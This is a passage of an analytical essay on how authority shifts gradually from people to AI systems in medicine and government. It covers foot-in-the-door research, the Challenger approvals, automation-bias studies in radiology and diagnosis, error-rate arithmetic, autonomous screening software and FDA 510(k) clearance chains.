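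In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. A little under half agreed if the earlier request had been about another issue or had been to sign a petition.

Later research found a much smaller effect. A meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), found a correlation of only 0.17 between getting the small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agree, that means roughly 58% agree with the small request and 42% without it. The gap between 76% and 17% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The meta-analysis also found that the technique worked only for prosocial topics,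 where agreeing seemed to help others.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in which the foot-in-the-door technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country by 2013. The technique can also backfire. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) attributes the technique's effects to several processes at once, including a wish to be consistent and a tendency to resist pressure. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier findings that people may resist if the second request comes too soon.

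A vendor who gets a small pilot approved may gain a slight psychological advantage, but these experiments are weak evidence that the effect would carry an institution through a long series of approvals. They tested individuals responding to strangers, who usually made only two requests. Volokh's hospital-style voting pattern, in which a first purchase makes the next step cheaper, does not depend on this psychological effect.

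### Separate approvals and the missing total

Suppose a city agency pays housing benefits. Its privacy office lets an AI system read claimants' bank records, on the understanding that a caseworker will look at anything it flags. The legal department lets the system send letters. The operations manager lets it suspend a payment when a claimant doesn't reply within ten days. Then the finance department sees that caseworkers overturn few flags and cuts their jobs.

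The system can now stop a family's rent money because of a misread bank transfer, without a caseworker, though none of the four offices approved that. The finance department removed the safeguard that the privacy office's approval depended on, probably without knowing about that condition. Each office can justify its own approval, but nobody is responsible for reviewing all four together. Even a careful new employee might assume from the earlier approvals that someone had already done so.

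NASA had safeguards meant to prevent this. Its Flight Readiness Review had four tiers, but Vaughan found that the upper tiers depended on the project groups for engineering information, so each tier tended to ratify the conclusion of the tier below. NASA's rules also required managers to report launch constraints to a higher level, but according to the Presidential Commission, the top two levels apparently didn't know about Mulloy's. The evening before the launch, engineers and managers discussed the cold by teleconference, and the Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

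The Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch Challenger were unaware of the recent history of O-ring problems. Vaughan holds that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and that how they defined the risk was what mattered. The record allows for both views. Top officials had explicitly accepted some erosion in March 1984, but the top-level review in February 1985 contained only one reference to the damage and nothing about the effect of cold. These officials knew there was a problem but lacked the details that might have changed their minds.

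### Learning or lowered standards

A precedent can also be good evidence. If a system has had no failures in n independent trials under the same conditions, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A dosing tool with no serious errors in 10,000 properly checked orders therefore probably makes fewer than three per 10,000, which gives a committee good reason to trust it more than on the first day. The space shuttle's record was much weaker evidence, because it had flown only 24 times without a disaster before the Challenger accident. By the same formula, that record was compatible with losing one flight in eight.

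Many slippery slopes also stop early. Airliners lost their flight engineers as cockpits became more automated, but they still fly with two pilots, despite long-standing predictions that one of them would go next. Histories of slippery slopes tend to leave out cases like this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* recalls a health official in Princeton who denied in 1993 that a rule about cigarette machines would lead to a total ban on smoking in public places; her commission later enacted a ban that included restaurants and taverns. People remember the example because her denial turned out to be wrong. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* claims only that one step makes the next more likely, not necessarily very likely.

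Voters can also reject a good proposal only because they fear what might follow, which Volokh calls the "slippery slope inefficiency." *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* adds that such arguments depend on people being bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, people may also be bad at telling sound slope arguments from unsound ones. A committee need not give up slope arguments for this reason, because it can check whether a particular mechanism is present, for instance by asking which members would change their vote once the system was paid for.

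A committee that is learning revises its estimate of the risk without changing how much risk it will accept, while one whose standards are slipping moves that limit to fit what has already happened. The difference shows when a result breaks a limit the committee wrote down beforehand. Suppose the hospital had decided at the outset to let the tool order doses alone only if fewer than one in 1,000 were harmful, as judged by doctors who hadn't seen the tool's suggestion. If the rate turns out to be one in 5,000, the committee has learned that the tool meets its limit and can approve it. If the rate is three in 1,000 and the committee approves the tool anyway, it has changed its standard. That may still be the right decision, perhaps because the doctors' own rate is five in 1,000, but the committee should justify the new limit openly instead of citing the tool's good record.

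NASA found 0.171 inches of erosion where its analysis allowed 0.090. Commission member Sally Ride, an astronaut, suggested to Mulloy that the result cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints too. Mulloy answered that the ring had been unable to seal from the beginning, and that a leak test at too low a pressure had missed this. NASA had since raised the test pressure. Test data supported this explanation, but it covered only one reason why a ring might not seal. Thiokol reported another the same month, based on bench tests. When the metal surfaces moved apart, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. A better leak test before launch couldn't rule out this problem, and NASA kept waiving the constraint.

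## Automation bias: why people catch fewer errors as a system improves

The hospital committee dropped the waiting period because doctors rarely vetoed the warfarin tool's orders. Vetoes may have been rare because the tool made few mistakes, or because doctors had stopped noticing its mistakes. Both can be true. We have good reason to expect people to catch a smaller share of a system's errors as those errors become rarer.

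Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a rational doctor would check a better tool less. Automation bias can also mislead people who believe they are checking. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In an *error of commission*, someone acts on wrong advice. A doctor might sign for 10 mg of warfarin because the tool proposed it, although the blood result on the same screen calls for 3 mg. In an *error of omission*, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. If the tool has no warning for a new antibiotic, the doctor may not think to look for an interaction.

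Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both types to attention in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). People who supervise an automated system usually have other work to do, and when the system performs well, they shift their attention to tasks that seem to need it more. Because the system is usually right, this rarely causes a problem, and they learn that they can safely check even less. Noticing a failure makes them pay more attention again, but this happens less often with a more reliable system. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome the problem. They also recognized that people may look at the right information without taking it in, so a record showing that a doctor opened the blood results doesn't prove that the doctor considered them.

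A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), supports part of this account. According to the review, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This comparison is between steady and varying accuracy, so it doesn't directly prove that raising average accuracy makes people less careful.

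People can also notice that a system is poor. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays along with the verdicts of an AI that was right in only 12 of 21 cases. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, although nobody told them the correct answers.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

A better system is harder to check partly because people trust it more, and partly because its errors are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the *low-prevalence effect* in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when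 one in a hundred did. People who almost never find a target tend to give up sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one.

For a person reviewing an AI system, the targets are the system's errors. If the warfarin tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a doctor may miss a larger share of the wrong doses because they are rarer, even if the doctor trusts the tool no more than before.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites research on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Accurate marks reduced the low-prevalence effect, but inaccurate ones led people to miss more cancers.

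### What wrong advice does to doctors

In the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested the correct category for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and the wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

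| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still got more than half of those cases wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

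These figures don't show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they didn't test the radiologists without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway. Every group also saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed.

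*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram readings with and without a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then read the same ones with AI support six weeks later. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The misses with AI were errors of omission, since the AI left the cancers unmarked and gave no wrong advice about them.

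The eye-tracking data fit the attentional account only loosely. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down about 6% from 0.47 without AI, while detection fell by almost half. Perhaps the readers looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

False alarms had the opposite effect. The AI wrongly marked 14 mammograms, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with its help, compared with 21% alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Each mark came with a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. Readers can inspect a marked area and reject the mark, but they have no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer.

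Language models give advice more persuasively, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

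Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Three of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the drop in scores on the three flawed cases was probably larger than this average. Twenty hours of training didn't prevent the problem, but the trial doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes.

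### How much of the effect comes from the AI

Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without having seen its advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases where they could see it and 38.8% of cases where they couldn't.

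Comparison with the hidden suggestions shows that seeing the AI's advice accounted for at most 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. The assistant also helped overall, with doctors including the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, though the study's data and code are public.

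In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) also compared people with themselves. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer with it. Earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. On average, the experts still did better with the AI.

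Research on advice often measures how far people move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight given to the AI's advice ranges from 0, when a person ignores it, to 1, when they adopt it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted almost as much as the expert's own. That may be sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert. Time pressure didn't make the experts switch to wrong answers more often, but it increased their reliance on the AI and made the resulting errors larger.

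Human advisers, like AI, can mislead doctors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined second readers in breast screening who saw a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. However, the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower with it, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%.

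Whether an experiment finds automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Many of the nine had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own work, which included all four that found no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

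That explanation can't account for every result, because Dratsch and Taib both found large effects when they tested professionals on their ordinary work. Knowing that no patient was at risk may have made the participants less careful than usual, while knowing they were in an experiment may have made them more careful. Neither study can show which influence was stronger.

Kahn and colleagues provide some evidence that a profession can make its members more careful users. They gave 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point a hypothetical target to identify, then offered advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, but the researchers say they can't prove that this teaching made the difference.

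### When people reject good advice

Some errors happen because people don't trust a system enough. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and the others had 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians who used GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions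 that contradicted their first impressions.

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were about 80% accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so they must have rejected roughly one correct suggestion in five. The simulated AI was right in 28 of the 40 test cases, so a radiologist who always agreed with it would have scored 70%. The inexperienced group's results work out to only about 62%, because they rejected too many correct suggestions as well as following too many wrong ones.

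### How many errors reach patients

A weaker reviewer doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If a system's error rate is e and the reviewer's catch rate is c, the rate at which errors reach patients is

e × (1 − c).

Suppose the warfarin tool proposes a wrong dose in 2% of orders and doctors catch 90% of the errors. The hospital then installs a version that is wrong in 1% of orders, and doctors become less vigilant.

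| Arrangement | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors caught per 10,000 orders | Errors reaching patients per 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 2% | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| Better tool, slightly weaker checking | 1% | 85% | 85 | 15 |
| Better tool, much weaker checking | 1% | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| Far better tool, no checking | 0.1% | 0% | 0 | 10 |

The better tool is safer as long as doctors still catch more than 80% of its errors. At 80%, the share they miss has doubled from 10% to 20%, which cancels the halving of the error rate. In general, a better system does more harm only if the share of missed errors grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

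The share of errors that doctors miss can't exceed 100%, so a large enough improvement makes a tool safer even if nobody checks it. If doctors used to catch 90% of the errors, the new tool has to make less than a tenth as many as the old one. If they caught only 50%, less than half as many is enough. A hospital therefore risks the most when its reviewers are good and the new tool is only a modest improvement.

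The low-prevalence effect alone is unlikely to make a better system more harmful. When targets fell from 10% to 1% of pictures in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the share that people missed rose only from 16% to 30%, so missed targets fell from 160 to 30 per 10,000 pictures. Misplaced trust could raise the miss rate further. In Taib's experiment, readers missed 29% of the unmarked cancers without AI and 61% with it, slightly more than twice as many. If a new tool affected readers that much, it would need to make fewer than half as many errors as the old one for them to miss fewer cancers. But Taib compared AI with no AI, and nobody has shown that an upgrade has an effect of that size.

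The committee would have trouble seeing any of this in its records. With the better tool and much weaker checking, corrections fall from 180 to 70 per 10,000 orders, which looks like a steep fall in errors. The number of errors has halved, but 50% more errors reach patients. A count of vetoes or corrections depends on both the error rate and the catch rate, so the committee can't work out either rate from that count.

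The formula also leaves out mistakes that reviewers add. Suppose doctors replace a correct dose with a wrong one at rate f. The total error rate becomes

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

With the better tool and a catch rate of 70%, 30 of the tool's errors get through per 10,000 orders. If doctors also wrongly change 1% of the 9,900 correct doses, they add 99 errors, for a total of 129. Without the doctors' check, there would be 100. Checking helps in this example only if doctors wrongly change fewer than about 0.7% of the correct doses. As a tool improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct doses to get wrong, so removing a check can make patients safer.

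That calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A doctor who needlessly adjusts doses by half a milligram but reliably stops a tenfold overdose may be worth keeping as a check, even if they add more errors than they remove. Before dropping the check, the hospital would need to know which errors doctors catch as well as how many.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One common proposal is to have people decide before they see the advice. They then have their own answer to compare with the system's, and any disagreement is hard to overlook. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which showing a recommendation first increased reliance on it, while letting people form a hypothesis first could lead to more accurate decisions.

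A direct comparison from 2026 is less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. The radiologists followed a wrong suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and still changed their decision to match a wrong suggestion in 33.9% when they decided first.

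The two percentages measure slightly different things. The first may include cases that a radiologist would have got wrong alone, as the doctors in the simulated consultations often did, while the second counts only correct first decisions that a radiologist then abandoned. Still, the result suggests that deciding first gives little protection if people can freely revise their answer.

The freedom to revise an answer also makes good advice useful. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, had 50 physicians answer four questions about a patient with chest pain, then let them change each answer after seeing GPT-4's response. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male actor as the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor. The study shows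 that physicians will change their answers, but it used a single case and no deliberately wrong advice, so it doesn't show that they can tell when they should. When the researchers tried the same case again in 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended a stress test within days, although the correct answer was to send the patient to the emergency department.

Having doctors decide before they see the tool's answer may be useful mainly for the record it creates. If a hospital stores each doctor's first answer, it can later check how often the doctor disagreed with the tool, switched to its answer, and was right to switch. Deciding first also keeps doctors practising a skill they might otherwise lose. But each doctor has to do the whole task before the tool can help, which removes most of the time savings that justified buying it. A committee that wants faster orders would therefore have an obvious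 reason to drop this step.

Showing people why a system made its suggestion had a larger effect in Pesapane's study. When the AI displayed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, the radiologists followed wrong suggestions about half as often, in 17.8% of cases when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second. The result is promising but not conclusive, because the study had only six readers. The heatmap session also came after two earlier readings of the same mammograms, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

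In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested cheaper remedies on a much larger scale. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy. At least a week earlier, the researchers had surveyed all the participants about their attitudes to AI without telling them the survey was connected to the task.

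The bonus had no consistent effect. This is evidence against the idea that people follow bad advice only because nobody pays them to check it, although a small bonus is hardly comparable to responsibility for a patient. Attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. This suggests that a hospital should include some sceptics among its reviewers. But the researchers only measured attitudes and didn't change them, so the results don't show that making an enthusiast more sceptical would have the same effect.

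Having to supply the right figure made people less likely to correct the AI and more likely to accept its mistakes. A hospital can easily create the same problem by letting doctors accept a dose with one click but making them type a reason to veto it. The extra work discourages vetoes. The rule may look like good record-keeping, and the committee may take the drop in vetoes as evidence that the tool needs less checking.

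## Clinical decision support: from advice to decisions without a clinician

Doctors reject most of the advice they get from some software. When a doctor enters a prescription, a hospital's ordering system typically compares it with the patient's allergies and other drugs and displays a warning if they conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports 7,098 warnings on 92,272 inpatient orders at one hospital. Doctors overrode 92% of the warnings. Override rates in the earlier studies it cites range from 58% to 96%.

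Many of those overrides were probably right. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked the medical records behind 382 medication alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The sample covered drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts is probably higher. But overriding can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that doctors who see too many useless alerts may dismiss the rare one that matters.

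But a doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it puts their own order through, whereas a doctor who signs a pre-filled order without reading it, as in the warfarin example, puts the software's order through. Hospitals can therefore use alerts for decades without giving the software authority over prescriptions. Alerts may still be useful, since decision support has been associated with large falls in medication errors at some hospitals.

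A hospital could change this with a single setting. Removing the override button for severe interactions would give the software a veto. The hospital could also let a model hide the warnings that doctors would probably dismiss. That would be a reasonable response to the flood of alerts, but the model would then decide which warnings doctors see.

### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

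European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. But double reading takes far more work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

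Breast cancer screening programs can save work by having AI replace one of two radiologists. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* describes a Swedish study in which one radiologist and an AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250.

Lång and colleagues tested a more selective arrangement in MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in southwest Sweden. Software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they read the images first without and then with the software's marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

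*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

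| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the rate without AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced them. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the confidence interval falls just inside that limit. This is good evidence that screening with AI is not much worse than screening without it at preventing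 interval cancers.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the AI never cleared a woman alone, but it now decided which women got a second reader. It also had some influence over recalls, because radiologists were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Radiologists normally need a reason to recall someone, but for these roughly 530 women they needed a reason to overrule the software.

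MASAI used one AI product in one country, and the same 16 radiologists did all the reading at a single centre. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis matters here because 23 of the 76 extra cancers were *in situ* (they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue). Still, the trial compared the whole new arrangement with the whole old one, which the warfarin committee never did.

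### Images that no radiologist reads

Software that signs off normal images has more authority, because no one looks at the cases it clears. Oxipit's ChestLink does this for chest X-rays. It received the European CE mark, required for sale in the EU, in March 2022, after more than a year in supervised pilots and over 500,000 processed X-rays, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*. In *AI autonomy in medical imaging*, Oxipit describes introducing it in stages at each hospital, starting with X-rays that radiologists have already read. The software reports an X-ray without a radiologist only when it is highly certain that there are no findings.

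Danish researchers later tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at hospitals around Copenhagen. They published the results in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, and AuntMinnie described the test in *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. The software recognised 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) as unsuitable for an automatic normal report. The radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. Some of that gap may come from findings that radiologists saw but thought too minor to mention, because the researchers could judge only the text of the reports. The gap was smaller for critical findings, with the software at 99.8% and the radiologists' reports at 93.5%.

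The same figures also mean that about one in thirteen automatic reports would have been wrong, because the software would have signed off 10 abnormal X-rays along with 120 normal ones. That share would be lower in a healthier population, since 72% of these patients had an abnormal X-ray. The 120 normal X-rays were only 7.8% of the total, well below the 15% to 40% of daily reporting that HospiMedica's article says ChestLink might automate.

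How much the software does alone depends on the certainty threshold it has to meet. If a hospital lowered that threshold, the software would sign more reports, even though its certificate and stated task stayed the same. Lowering the threshold is therefore a step towards handing over control, even if the hospital treats it as a technical adjustment. In RSNA's *Using AI to Exclude Pathology on X-rays*, the Danish radiologist Louis Plesner says researchers had already shown that AI could exclude disease with high confidence, but that the right threshold was unknown before his group's study of 1,961 patients.

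In breast screening, AI has also moved from advising clinicians to making decisions without them. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which software cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This cut the radiologists' work by 63.6%. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The increase in recalls was too large to meet the study's non-inferiority criterion, although Allegretto reports that the criterion was met. Neither rate includes cancers that appear between screenings, which are the main danger when nobody reads an image.

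In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for software that does the same job in organised screening programmes. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's headline study had tested a different arrangement. According to MedTech Dive, that study, which Vara funded, compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported double reading. Radiologists found more cancers with AI, but they were still reading the mammograms. Vara may have given the certifying body other evidence, but good results from software that helps a radiologist don't show what happens without one.

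*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed to support replacing the radiologist "has not been produced". The Spanish study has since provided some, though for another company's software.

Vara's main safeguard is a monitoring system. Vara says it tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if something goes wrong. Such monitoring is useful. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI had to have its threshold reset when it was run at 12 British sites, because the images differed from the earlier test data. But a cancer in a mammogram that nobody read may not be found for two years, so daily monitoring can detect a faulty scanner much sooner than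 it can detect a gradual rise in missed cancers.

### One decision about diabetic eye disease

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which has more independence than any of these systems. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives its result without a clinician interpreting the images. It works in primary-care offices, where there is usually no eye specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

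The authorisation followed a prospective trial in 900 people with diabetes, held in the kind of office where the system would later be used. The system correctly identified 87.2% of the people with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. Sánchez notes that it met targets set before the trial, and that no specialist checked its results at the point of care. The trial therefore tested the full task that the FDA was about to hand over to the system.

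The FDA made this large transfer of authority in one decision, after comparing the system with a written standard. Utah's pilot for prescription renewals, by contrast, withdraws doctors' review in stages. The FDA's system missed about one case in eight, and anyone who thinks the standard was too low can find that figure in one trial and object to one decision.

The comparison with a specialist may also be the wrong one, because many people with diabetes never get their eyes checked. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a later randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people who completed screening to 100%. A system that misses one case in eight can find more disease than a specialist whom patients never visit. The paper also notes that without a clinician, the system no longer gets continual feedback on its answers. The 2018 trial was good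 evidence for starting to use the system, but it can't show that the system is still as accurate years later.

### Clearance by resemblance to an earlier device

The FDA reviewed the eye system through its *De Novo* pathway, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Most AI devices take a quicker route called 510(k). *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) explains that the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to a device already on the market, known as the *predicate*. The predicate may have reached the market by resembling an earlier device, and so on, so the baseline for comparison can move with each new device.

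The best-known example is a DePuy artificial hip that the FDA cleared without a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates and found an ancestry of 95 devices going back more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation.

AI devices have chains of predicates too. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. They relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 137 had also come through 510(k) and 50 didn't use AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* found a few intensive care devices whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

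Few of these devices have strong clinical evidence. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 of the 691 AI devices cleared by 2023 used the 510(k) pathway, and only six had reported a randomised trial. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* concludes that clearance shows equivalence to a predicate device, but not that patients benefit.

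That weakness in the evidence doesn't by itself mean that the devices have gained authority. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that equivalence also covers a device's intended use. A company would therefore have trouble clearing software that reports X-rays on its own by comparing it with software that only highlights suspicious areas. A chain of predicates can take AI into new diseases and new types of image while a doctor keeps the final say in every case. The counts of predicates don't record how much authority each device has, so they can't show whether it has grown. The FDA has separate rules for changes that accumulate within a single device.

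A De Novo authorisation can also start a chain of clearances, since later manufacturers may use the new device as their predicate. Four of the 141 predicates in 2024 were De Novo devices. An authorisation that rested on a trial of the full task can then support later clearances that don't rest on such a trial.

### Software outside the regulator's review

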